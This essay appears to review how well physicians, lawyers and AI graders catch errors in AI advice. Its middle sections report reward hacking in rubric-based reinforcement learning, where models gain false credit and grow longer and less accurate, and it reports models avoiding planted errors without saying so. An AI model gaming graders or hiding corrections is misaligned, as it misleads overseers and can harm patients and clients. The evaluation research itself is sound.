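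Two physicians who agree that an answer is fine may both have missed the same mistake. Measuring how often this happens requires text with known errors. Farrow and colleagues planted such errors, but the clinicians who reviewed them saw the changes highlighted and so could not miss them.

In a more realistic test in 2025, Joshua Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, and checked whether the physicians corrected them before sending. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. At least 13 of the 20 missed the errors in each flawed draft, and only one physician corrected all four. Epocrates adds that physicians sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unchanged. Even so, 90% of the physicians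 called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe.

Four flawed drafts are too few to show which kinds of mistakes physicians miss most. The physicians were also trying to answer messages, and might have found more if someone had asked them to look for errors. Other studies have found better detection on different tasks. Fox and colleagues, who tested AI checks of clinical notes, collected these figures:

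| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Decide whether a clinical text contains a wrong statement | Two physicians were right 81% and 69% of the time |
| Find omissions with the source document alongside | Clinicians found 50.4% |
| Find missing words that the rest of the text reveals | Twelve radiologists found 42% to 92%, with a mean of 61.8% |

The first row comes from MEDEC, a set of clinical texts that each contain either one error or none. Fox and colleagues gave a GPT model 300 of these texts, 156 with an error and 144 without. At a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of the correct texts, the model found 51.3% of the errors. It therefore judged about 70% of the texts correctly, close to the weaker of the two physicians. The physicians and the model judged different selections of texts, so this rough comparison shows only that their accuracy was in the same range.

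Fox and colleagues also cite a five-country study in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer reported errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The clinicians may have missed most of the errors, or the automated reviewer may have raised many false alarms. Asking more clinicians may not resolve this, because in another study that Fox and colleagues cite, ten clinicians agreed only weakly on whether an automated reviewer's warnings were justified (Gwet's AC1 of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement).

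Omissions should be hard for people to catch too. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro and colleagues (2025) had medical residents act out consultations and then review 44 notes written by two commercial AI scribes. The residents identified 127 errors, 88 of them omissions, in 31 of the notes. Biro and colleagues point out that a doctor has to remember the consultation to notice an omission, whereas a false statement is visible in the note. Because nobody planted these errors, the study can't show how many the residents missed. In the experiment with patient messages, physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the factual errors. Many model graders catch omissions far less often than false statements, so physicians may have an advantage on omissions, though they still miss most of them.

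### When wrong advice looks well supported

Physicians sometimes abandon a correct judgment after reading an AI answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians multiple-choice questions about skin disease. After answering alone, the physicians saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answers. The advice raised their overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

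In 48 cases, the physician started with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one. Physicians kept the right answer in 31 of these cases (64.6%). They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where no source seemed to support the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign convincing sources at random, so some of the questions with such sources may have been harder. But the difference is large, and it matters for subtle errors because they usually appear in fluent, well-referenced answers.

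In a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased AI recommendations also lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). Physicians can also make the opposite mistake. In the NOHARM trial, they often left out good recommendations from the AI.

NYU Langone Health saw similar problems when it tried AI-written summaries for 100 general medicine admissions. Residents edited them less than physician-written summaries, but attending physicians then found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts, Becker's Hospital Review reports in *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*.

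Human review can still remove many errors. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation tools, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes produced by speech recognition. Such notes may contain garbled words that are easier to notice than a wrong dose in a fluent sentence. For newer AI scribes, *From authoring to editing* argues that published studies have focused on time saved and workload, and have not measured whether the reviewing clinician catches the mistakes.

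### Errors in the reference answers

If physicians overlook errors, some will end up in the reference texts that researchers use to test models. Fox and colleagues' audit compared 98 notes written by clinicians with the consultation transcripts and found discrepancies in every note. Material discrepancies averaged 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. In the first collection, the audit rated 345 of 1,030 discrepancies of all kinds as critical. These figures probably overstate the number of real mistakes, because AI models carried out the audit and doctors may leave details out of a note on purpose.

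Stinard (2026) audited 120 questions from *ClinicalBench*, a test about hospital records, and reports that 56% of the reference answers were defective. Some treated a relative's illness as the patient's own. Software had generated the reference answers and physicians had corrected only 54 of them, so the result is better evidence about light checking than about answers that experts write themselves. Stinard, an emergency physician, also built the benchmark and did the audit alone.

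HealthBench's expert-written criteria contain mistakes as well, including the penalty for correct first aid that physicians found when they adapted the test for Japan. Such mistakes distort the comparison between graders and physicians. If a physician accepts a wrong dose and the model rejects it, the model's correct verdict counts as a disagreement. A model that catches errors physicians miss could therefore get a lower agreement score than one that misses the same errors. To find out which grader is better, researchers need errors they can identify without relying on physicians to notice them, such as planted ones.

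### What the 99.6% figure shows

OpenAI's physician advisors rated 99.6% of ChatGPT for Clinicians' responses safe and accurate before launch. They tested it in 6,924 conversations during their daily work on patient care, documentation and research, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool*.

This is good evidence that obvious errors were rare. A doctor would probably notice if the product recommended the wrong treatment for a familiar condition, and a doctor asking about a real patient may know facts that no benchmark grader has.

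The figure says less about subtle errors, because it counts only the problems that reviewers noticed. If they never object to a sound response, then

share of responses with errors = share flagged ÷ share of flawed responses that reviewers notice

Reviewers flagged 0.4% of responses, which would be the true error rate if they noticed every flawed response. If they noticed a third, as in the experiment with patient messages, the true rate would be 1.2%, and 98.8% of responses would still be safe and accurate. If they noticed a tenth, it would be 4%. The uncertainty is greater for particular types of errors. For example, if reviewers noticed only one wrong cut-off in twenty, the true number would be twenty times the number they reported.

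A second reviewer would not necessarily reveal the problem. If there was one response per conversation, 0.4% is about 28 responses. Two physicians could flag 28 responses each, with no overlap, and still agree on 99.2% of the 6,924. Such ratings can also be unreliable. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) reports a blinded evaluation in which expert raters' intraclass correlation had a median of 0.45 for ratings on a scale but only 0.19 for yes-or-no questions about safety. The safety figure was low partly because raters answered "yes" to several of these questions almost every time, which left few differences between consultations to measure.

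OpenAI could estimate its reviewers' detection rate by mixing responses with planted errors into the ones they check. If reviewers flagged 60 of 200 planted errors, their detection rate would be 30%, and the observed 0.4% error rate would imply a true rate of about 1.3%, assuming natural errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. Separate detection rates for errors in doses, errors in cut-offs, and omissions would be even more useful.

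The detection rate also matters after launch, because OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Clinicians* instructs clinicians to verify information independently as appropriate and leaves them responsible for all care decisions. If the advisors tended to miss a certain kind of error in testing, other physicians will probably miss it when treating patients.

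## What happens when models are trained to raise their rubric scores?

In published experiments with small models, training on rubric scores raised the scores but often made the answers longer, less accurate and less relevant. Weak graders cause part of the problem by giving credit too easily. The rest remains even with a better grader, because most rubrics have far more criteria about what to include than what to avoid.

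### From score to reward

Reinforcement learning improves a model by rewarding its better answers. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check whether an answer is right. Medical advice rarely allows such a check, so some developers use the rubric score as the reward. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied how this goes wrong. They work at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Their formula differs slightly from HealthBench's:

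reward = (points of positive criteria met + points of negative criteria avoided) ÷ (all points, ignoring minus signs)

The levothyroxine rubric has 25 positive points and a penalty of 8, so the total is 33. The answer that earned 20 points and did not suggest stopping the tablets gets (20 + 8)/33 = 0.85. If it did suggest stopping them, it would get 20/33 = 0.61.

For each question, the model writes several answers (16 in this experiment) and the grader scores them all. The training algorithm, GRPO, then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

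Suppose two of the 16 answers differ only in the starting dose, which is 100 micrograms in one and 10 milligrams in the other. No criterion names the dose, so both get 0.85, and training treats them the same. If the answer with the overdose also asks about heart disease, pregnancy and other medicines, it gets a perfect 33/33 and scores higher than the correct one. Training then makes the whole text more likely, including the wrong dose. An error that no criterion registers leaves one score too high in a test, but in training it also means that the model doesn't learn to stop making the error.

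### Credit that stronger judges reject

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical questions with rubrics from RubricHub, the AI-written collection that includes many specific facts. One run used GPT-4o mini as the grader and another used GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model. On medical criteria, GPT-4o mini agreed with the majority of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) 82.9% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed 92.1% of the time. GPT-4o mini is much cheaper, which is partly why developers still use graders like it.

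Every 25 training steps, the researchers tested the model on the same 300 questions, which it had not trained on. They picked out the criteria that the training grader had credited since the previous test and asked the three leading models to judge them. A credit counted as false only if all three rejected it:

share of false new credit = (points of newly credited criteria that all three judges reject) ÷ (points of all newly credited criteria)

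This share rose from 39% to 65% with a weak grader, GPT-4o mini, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. In parallel runs on science questions, it rose from 63% to 75% with the weak grader and stayed between 19% and 28% with the strong one.

The 65% covers only credit gained since the previous test, and the model trained with the weak grader did improve overall. Its score from the three judges rose from 0.25 to 0.38 after 250 steps, then fell to 0.36. The scores GPT-4o mini gave it were at or near their highest when training ended, so a developer who watched only those scores would have had no reason to stop earlier.

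HealthBench scores followed a similar path. The untrained model scored 0.214 on 1,000 conversations. When trained with the weak grader, it peaked at 0.293 and then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain. When trained with the strong grader, it ended at 0.316. Larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, were just as prone to false credit under the weak grader. Their share of false credit also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

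The researchers found a warning sign that requires no outside judge. They showed the model the rubric, let it write an answer, and measured how much less likely the model was to write the same answer without the rubric. This gap narrows as the model learns to follow the rubric. In every run, it was narrowest within 100 steps of the point where the three judges' scores peaked. But the measure depends on the rubric, so it can't detect errors the rubric doesn't cover.

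### Three kinds of false credit

The four runs produced 53,447 false credits. GPT-5.4 explained what went wrong in each, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three kinds. One criterion in the data illustrates all three. It requires an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The answers below are invented.

| Kind of false credit | Share | Answer that wrongly gets the points |
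|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | "In pregnancy, plasma volume rises more than red cell mass." It does not mention dilution. |
| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | "Slightly low haemoglobin is common in pregnancy." A reader could infer the reason, but the answer never gives it. |
| Matching only the topic | 29.4% | "Pregnancy causes many changes in your blood." |

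The third kind also includes cases where the grader accepted a related but different idea. It matters most for subtle errors. A criterion that states the correct dose helps only if the grader compares the numbers. A grader that checks only for the drug's name would give a wrong dose full credit.

GPT-4o mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B. The mix of error types hardly changed between graders, between subjects or during training, so a better grader apparently makes the same kinds of mistakes less often.

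Two other projects tried to reduce false credit. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for high marks given for information missing from the answer. It reports gains on medical tasks from combining explicit checks for the required information with rubrics that adapt during training. In *ClinAlign* (2026), physicians edited rubrics drafted by AI. Training on the edited rubrics worked better than training on the drafts, partly because vague criteria had been easy to exploit.

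### Higher scores, worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether a strong grader solves the problem by comparing the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader to its untrained version on 500 medical questions. The three leading models judged each pair of answers twice, once using the rubric and once making an open-ended judgment without it. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging without it.

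| Open-ended rating (1–7) | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

This is probably because about 90% of the rubrics' points reward an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% depend on avoiding errors or other faults. Training raised the model's share of the available points for including things from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its share of the points for avoiding things fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, where its score rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. The open-ended judges still gave the trained model a slightly lower safety rating.

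Answers also grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters on average. As the model met more of the criteria about what to include, its answers to the same question tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed (−0.01). The extra errors seem to come mainly from longer answers rather than a higher error rate. They still matter, because one wrong dose is enough to harm a patient.

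The 78.4% partly reflects the open-ended judges' instructions to rate conciseness and pay special attention to false claims. The decline was milder on HealthBench questions, where the overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41 and the judges preferred the untrained model in 57% of the comparisons where both methods produced a winner. Mahmoud and colleagues link the milder result to HealthBench's rubrics, where 22.5% of the points concern things to avoid. But the model did not train on those rubrics and the open-ended judges did not see them, so the rubrics can't be the reason the judges' ratings fell less. It is still unknown whether training on physician-written rubrics would do less damage.

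No physician compared the trained and untrained answers. In a separate check against about 3,200 verdicts by medical experts, the three judges had macro F1 scores of 0.80 to 0.81, which is good compared with how well physicians agree with each other. GPT-OSS-120B also scored 0.80, so when its verdict differs from the three judges' verdicts, it isn't necessarily wrong. The researchers ran each training set-up only once and tested the preference reversal only on the 7-billion-parameter model. A much larger model might have enough knowledge to add content without adding as many errors.

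### Making criteria count together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found an even larger decline and attributes it to calculating rewards by adding up points. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, another small model, and its ordinary rubric score on HealthBench rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on the physicians' criteria in HealthBench Consensus, which the researchers call appropriateness and did not use in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

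In one conversation, the user's whole message was "My baby has a fever." The trained model's reply was more than 10,000 characters long and failed both physician criteria, one of which required that the referral to care not be buried in text. In another case, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters.

The researchers saw the incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Naming an extra checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Adding a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9. A harmless paraphrase moved the reward by about one point, so the last two changes were barely penalized, if at all. A model could drop the key advice, name one more item and still get a higher reward.

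Their fix, ProRubric, uses an AI model to turn each checklist into two to five groups of criteria that follow the stages of care. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. Suppose one group for the feverish baby has three criteria worth 10 points each: ask the baby's age, say when a fever is an emergency, and put that advice first. An answer that meets only the first two gets 20 points if the criteria count separately, but none if they count together.

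| Reward used in training | Rubric score | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum, with half the maximum answer length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewriting | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the grader | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Ordinary rubric training lowered appropriateness by 28.1 points. ProRubric recovered 10.8 of those points and also improved the rubric score, but the trained model remained 17.3 points less appropriate than the untrained one. Its answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training, because the points for different groups still add up, so including more material can earn more points.

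Limiting length alone barely helped, which supports the paper's argument about adding up separate verdicts. But in medicine, having the grader read the whole list and give one overall score worked as well as ProRubric, so ProRubric's grouping may be unnecessary. This complicates rubric design, because separate verdicts help a grader notice omissions, but adding them up produces a score that is easy to exploit during training.

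Reinforcement learning may not be the best use of these rubrics. When the researchers instead trained the model to imitate answers that had scored well on the rubrics, appropriateness rose to 66.3.

The AI model DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged appropriateness. It agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with each other (balanced F1 of 0.62 versus 0.65), but agreed less well on criteria about complex responses (0.45 versus 0.57). Open-ended judges also disagreed about the repaired model. Excluding ties, DeepSeek preferred the untrained model's answers in 33% of comparisons and GPT-5.6 Luna in 80%. ProRubric can still reward a wrong dose if neither the criteria nor the stated failures mention it.

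### Counting needless and false sentences

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, address that gap more directly with a reward called FORK. It splits an answer into sentences and asks a grader which ones are necessary and which are correct. With recall as the weighted share of criteria met, the basic version is

precision = (sentences that are both necessary and correct) ÷ (all sentences)

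reward = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

To judge whether each sentence is necessary, the grader matches it to the criteria it helps to meet. Each criterion has one unit of credit, shared among the sentences that help to meet it. If an answer gives the same advice in four places, each of those sentences gets only a quarter of the credit and may count as unnecessary.

Ryu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model that Mahmoud and colleagues had used. They also tried simpler repairs, including Mahmoud and colleagues' suggestion to give more weight to criteria about what to avoid. In the table, the win rate is the trained model's score when GPT-5.4 compared it with the untrained model.

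| Reward | Recall | Precision | Length (characters) | Win rate, RubricHub | Win rate, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – | – |
| Ordinary rubric score | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% | 7.1% |
| More weight on things to avoid | 36.4% | 24.2% | 9,106 | 8.5% | 6.3% |
| Two generic criteria added, on necessity and accuracy | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% | 18.5% |
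| New criteria added throughout training | 38.7% | 26.8% | 8,736 | 10.6% | 22.1% |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% | 74.1% |

The simpler fixes hardly helped, probably because one more accuracy criterion carries little weight among dozens that reward extra content. In one example, a user asked whether allergies can cause a cough. The model trained with FORK answered once, while the model trained on the ordinary rubric score answered, signed off with "Stay well! Qwen", and then started again several times.

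Training with FORK left factual accuracy slightly below where it started, but well above where ordinary rubric training left it. The rating for factual correctness was 4.90 before training, 3.77 after ordinary rubric training and 4.81 after training with FORK. The higher win rate came from better ratings for completeness and safety. Even FORK's published answer about the cough contains a subtle error, describing the nasal spray Flonase as available by prescription although American pharmacies have sold it without one for years.

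A dangerous dose also lowers this reward only slightly. An answer with 20 sentences, 16 of them necessary and correct, has a precision of 0.80. If its recall is also 0.80, its reward is 0.80. If the dose in one of the 16 sentences becomes a hundredfold overdose, precision falls to 0.75 and the reward to 0.77. The error is penalized, but no more than a wrong humidity setting would be. FORK's grader also judged correctness without looking anything up, and its verdicts had a correlation of 0.70 with those of three leading models. GPT-5.4 also used the judging instructions from Mahmoud and colleagues, which favour the concise and accurate answers that FORK rewards, although FORK did even better with a different set of instructions.

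*ConRub-Med* (2026) reports a similar benefit from a simpler change, letting the grader subtract points for incorrect content instead of only withholding credit. Compared with ordinary met-or-not-met scoring, this produced shorter answers and a higher average on medical benchmarks (51.5 against 49.3), even though rewards during training were lower.

### What the leading companies have said

OpenAI has said that physicians' judgments help train its models, but it has not made clear publicly whether it uses rubric scores as the reward. Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of health AI, said in a February 2026 interview (The Cognitive Revolution's *Universal Medical Intelligence*) that the company's closest physician advisers help turn doctors' input into "evals and model training data". He also described using reinforcement learning to learn from experts' combined opinions.

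On the OpenAI Podcast episode *Building AI for better healthcare* (2026), his colleague Nate Gross said that HealthBench's criteria help the company find weaknesses and decide where to do "additional post training", meaning training after a model's initial training on a large amount of text. He could have meant using the criteria as a reward, or only using them to choose what to work on. In June 2026, OpenAI described the rubrics based on physicians' feedback as measurement tools. However, a guide that OpenAI (2025) published in the month of HealthBench's release shows outside developers how to train on rubric scores, using artificial data modelled on part of the benchmark.

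Other companies have said less. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Meta trained its model Muse Spark on a clinical dataset compiled with more than 1,000 physicians, and the model beat GPT-5.4 on HealthBench Hard. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) reports that the recruitment company Mercor supplies professionals, including doctors, to create training data for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Neither account explains whether the doctors write rubrics or whether a model trains on rubric scores.

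The strongest models do not show the collapse seen in the small ones. GPT-6 Astra scores near the maximum on HealthBench Consensus, where the small model's score fell to 26.0. OpenAI also reports that the share of ChatGPT's health responses with at least one flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months. The company did not give the rate itself, and automated monitors flagged the problems. Like graders, these monitors can miss a wrong but plausible dose. If training relies partly on physicians' judgments, the errors that physicians tend to overlook may also go uncorrected. Singhal said in the interview that models already outperform physicians in some narrow ways and that supervising them there requires further research.

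## Do rubrics for legal and financial advice miss the same errors?

Rubrics for legal and financial advice probably miss many of the same errors as medical rubrics, because they use the same scoring method and cover only what their writers listed. There is much less direct evidence than in medicine. Nobody appears to have planted errors in answers to PRBench, the main public benchmark in these fields, and counted how often the score fell. Smaller tests suggest that rubrics can catch wrong figures in financial answers if the rubrics state the correct figures, and that a model grading legal writing can badly overrate it even with the official criteria.

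### PRBench

Scale AI released PRBench in November 2025 with 600 finance tasks and 500 legal ones. According to Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues' *PRBench* (2025), 182 professionals wrote the tasks and their 19,356 criteria. The legal experts have law degrees, and the finance experts have a master's degree, a chartered financial analyst qualification or at least six years of experience.

Each task has 10 to 30 criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. For each criterion, the writers first chose one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a number within that level. The scoring formula is the same as HealthBench's. A separate group of experts checked the criteria and accepted 93.9% of them, but that figure doesn't account for any criteria the writers left out.

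One published finance task is to recommend early warnings that a bank should set to keep its liquidity coverage ratio (liquid assets divided by the cash it could lose in 30 days of stress) above the legal minimum. The rubric has 17 criteria, which all add points, for a total of 124. One criterion gives the formula for the ratio, so an answer with the wrong formula should not earn that criterion's 10 points. Another awards 10 points for at least three numerical triggers without specifying their values. The legal minimum is 100%, so a trigger at 60% would warn the bank only after it had fallen below the minimum, but an answer with that trigger could still earn the 10 points.

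To check PRBench's grading, two experts and several models marked answers to 101 tasks. The kappa was 0.589 between the two experts and 0.603 between the experts and o4-mini, the standard grader. Both are well above the kappa of about 0.36 between physicians on HealthBench. One likely reason is that the physicians applied generic criteria, while PRBench's experts applied criteria written for each question.

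When the *Professional Reasoning Benchmark* (PRBench) was released, the best scores were 0.50 for law and 0.51 for finance. Scale Labs now lists Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 first in both, with 61.56 out of 100 in law and 59.54 in finance. Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale AI in 2025. In law, GPT-6 Astra (48.36) and Claude Opus 5.5 (47.58) score slightly below o3 (48.57), a much older model from 2025. The two newer models are much stronger on most other tests, so PRBench scores may depend heavily on how much of the experts' checklist an answer happens to cover.

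### A missing deadline

Take an invented case. A translator in California has a written contract with a client who never paid. The payment fell due three years and ten months ago, and she asks what to do. Her question comes with five criteria:

- +10: explains that she can claim the unpaid fee as a breach of contract
- +8: tells her to send a written demand for payment
- +6: tells her to collect the contract, invoices and messages
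- +4: suggests mediation
- −8: suggests threatening to report the client to the police

An answer explains the claim, drafts the demand, lists the documents and recommends three months of mediation before going to court. It scores 28/28 on the rubric. But California generally allows four years to sue on a written contract, and the user has only two months left, so she will probably lose her claim if she follows the advice.

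Adding a 10-point criterion helps, but how much depends on its wording. The table compares this answer with two others that are identical except for the part about the deadline. The usual limit in New York is six years.

| Rubric | No deadline given | "Six years" | "Four years" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five criteria above | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Plus: mentions a deadline for suing | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
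| Plus: states that she has four years from the missed payment | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |

The vaguer criterion catches a missing deadline but gives credit for a wrong one, which could be more harmful than leaving it out because she would think she still has time.

PRBench has a category of criteria for correct procedure, and its definition mentions deadlines, but individual rubrics may still omit the relevant deadline. In a published legal task, a lawyer in New Hampshire asks how to defend a client indicted for recording a police officer. The rubric has several criteria about arguments for dismissing the indictment, but none about when to file the motion. A lawyer may already know the deadline, but almost half of PRBench's legal questions come from non-experts, who may not.

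### How well graders agree with experts elsewhere

In *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading free-text legal answers, Nagl found that few studies of legal graders report how well their human experts agree with each other. Legal Research Bench, which covers American law, and *PLawBench* (2026), which covers Chinese legal practice, both report this agreement. In finance, *FrontierFinance* (2026) reports similar checks for long tasks done on a computer.

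| Benchmark | Model grader with experts | Experts or graders with each other |
|---|---|---|
| PRBench | kappa 0.60 | kappa 0.59 |
| Legal Research Bench | kappa 0.71–0.73 | kappa 0.64 |
| PLawBench | correlation 0.72–0.86 | correlation 0.84–0.88 |
| FrontierFinance | correlation 0.63 | correlation 0.99 |

The model's lead over the attorneys on Legal Research Bench is partly due to an uneven comparison. The paper compared the model with the majority vote of three attorneys, which is steadier than any one attorney's vote, but compared the attorneys with one another. On FrontierFinance, the rubric raised the model's correlation with experts from 0.204 to 0.627. Human graders using the rubric agreed with one another almost perfectly, so expert disagreement can't explain why the correlation wasn't higher.

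Good average agreement can also hide large mistakes. A Polish study, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), tested AI models on the written exam for the board that hears public procurement appeals. The models made serious errors, citing statutes that do not exist and applying real ones to the wrong points. According to Nagl, the official committee failed all three model-written judgments, giving them 8 to 37 points out of 100. GPT-4o gave them 85 to 90, although it had the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. The comparison covers only three texts, and GPT-4o is an old model.

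Grading works better on narrower questions. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model graded answers about statutes by comparing them with official answers. Human raters judged 28% of the answers wrong, and the model passed only about one in 31 of those. Its more common mistake was rejecting correct answers that lacked detail.

### Tests with known errors

The closest equivalent to the medical planted-error test comes from finance. In *FinAutoRubric*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) altered 50 answers and graded them again. The score fell for 41, stayed the same for eight and rose for one. With each tie counted as half, the paired AUROC is (41 + 4)/50 = 0.90, compared with 0.599 on HealthBench.

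Experts wrote only general guidance for these rubrics. A model then researched the expected values for each question before anyone had answered it, and a second model, from a different company, reopened every source and recalculated every value. The rubrics therefore contain many of the figures that a good answer needs, which probably explains much of the difference from HealthBench. The test included only 50 answers, too few to show which kinds of financial error the rubrics still miss.

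*LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues, 2025) tested AI judges on 150 ordinary answers about contracts and 20 that were deliberately wrong or partly wrong. It compared two general-purpose judges with its own method, which splits an answer into separate points and checks each against the contract. The general-purpose judges' correctness scores had almost no correlation with those of legal experts (0.018 and −0.001), while the new method's had a correlation of 0.700. The new method's correlation was only 0.354 for relevance, a score that also covers omissions. Checking point by point also raised the experts' agreement with each other on correctness from 0.77 to 0.88, but left their agreement on relevance almost unchanged, at 0.53 and 0.54. Most of the researchers work for Robin AI, a legal software company, and the paper does not report separately how many of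 the 20 planted answers the method caught.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varied the overall quality of answers instead of planting errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers meant to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" for 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a set of exercises based on work at large law firms. Fifty-one lawyers either scored answers with the expert-written rubrics or chose the better of two. The rubric scores favoured the intended better answer at a rate of 0.542, calculated in the same way as paired AUROC. Direct comparison reached 0.669 and took less than half the time. On individual criteria, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties.

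This does not show that lawyers should abandon rubrics. The better answers were usually longer, and Yang and colleagues estimate that about two-thirds of direct comparison's advantage over chance is associated with length. Removing that share would leave a rate of about 0.56, close to the rubrics' result. The answers also differed in depth, precision and judgment, and a rubric that measures those qualities poorly might still catch a missed deadline.

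Models can also avoid an error without reporting it. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), eight models acted as judges in court cases where counsel's material contained a planted error. The models adopted the error in 2.9% of 3,832 rulings. But they openly corrected it in only 9% with an ordinary prompt, and in 25% when the prompt stated their duty to do so. Claude Opus 5 corrected it most often, in 53% and 84% of rulings respectively. Someone who used such a model to review legal advice might get a sound conclusion and never learn about the mistake.

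### Which medical results should carry over

Some results from medicine follow from the scoring method, so they should apply in any field. Errors that no criterion covers will usually leave the score unchanged, and an answer's good points will offset its bad ones. If the bank's 124-point rubric had a 10-point penalty for advice that could ruin the bank, an answer giving that advice would score only 0.08 lower.

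Legal rubrics will probably miss made-up court cases as easily as medical rubrics miss the invented studies that Farrow and colleagues planted in answers, because the answer still contains the sentences that earn points. The New Hampshire rubric penalises an answer for mentioning one specific real case, but no lawyer can list every case that a model might invent.

The error rates and the ranking of error types may not carry over. A dose is often one detail among many in medical advice, whereas someone with a financial question may ask for a figure directly, so the rubric is more likely to include it. That could make wrong numbers easier to catch in finance, as the 50 altered answers suggest. Contract reviews resemble clinical notes more than medical advice, because the grader can check the answer against a source document for missing terms, which isn't possible for advice given without documents,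 like the translator's.

Omissions can go unnoticed even when there is a source document to check against. In an example from *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test based on Korean court decisions, a small model accepted a summary that gave the main holding but left out the reasoning behind it. The legal expert rejected the summary because the missing material was legally essential.

### What differs between the fields

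Location affects some medical advice, such as which emergency number to call, but it can change a legal answer entirely. PRBench's questions span 114 countries and 47 American jurisdictions, and its writers were encouraged to indicate where the user was, which real users often forget to do. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of a tenant whose landlord will not repair the heating. It would be false to state one deadline that applies everywhere, and a refusal would leave the tenant without help. The recommended answer explains how to request repairs but asks for the location and the date of notice before stating a deadline.

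A rubric can reward a model for addressing missing facts if it lists those facts. *Thomson* (2026), a report on further training of large AI models, describes a test that uses this kind of rubric. In one question, a goat injures two farmhands, but the user does not mention which state's law applies or who owns the goat. A model earns credit for naming either gap, asking about it or making its answer conditional on it. The score gives more weight to finding real gaps than to avoiding unnecessary questions.

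Harm from bad legal or financial advice also tends to appear later than harm from bad medical advice. A large overdose can make a patient ill within hours, but a badly witnessed will may cause no trouble until the person who made it dies, and a poor pension choice may take decades to show. Experts who write rubrics in these fields therefore get less feedback about which mistakes matter. Even when the outcome is known, it may be misleading. Yang and colleagues point out that a strong legal brief can lose because the facts are bad, and a reckless investment can make money.

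Correct answers also change faster, and an outdated rubric rewards outdated advice. If California shortened its limit to three years, an answer with the new limit would score 0.74 under the most specific version of the translator's rubric, and one with the old limit would score 1.00. To address this, Lee and colleagues give each rubric a cut-off date and accept only sources from before it. They also note that financial institutions have different compliance rules and definitions of risk, so one public rubric cannot suit them all.

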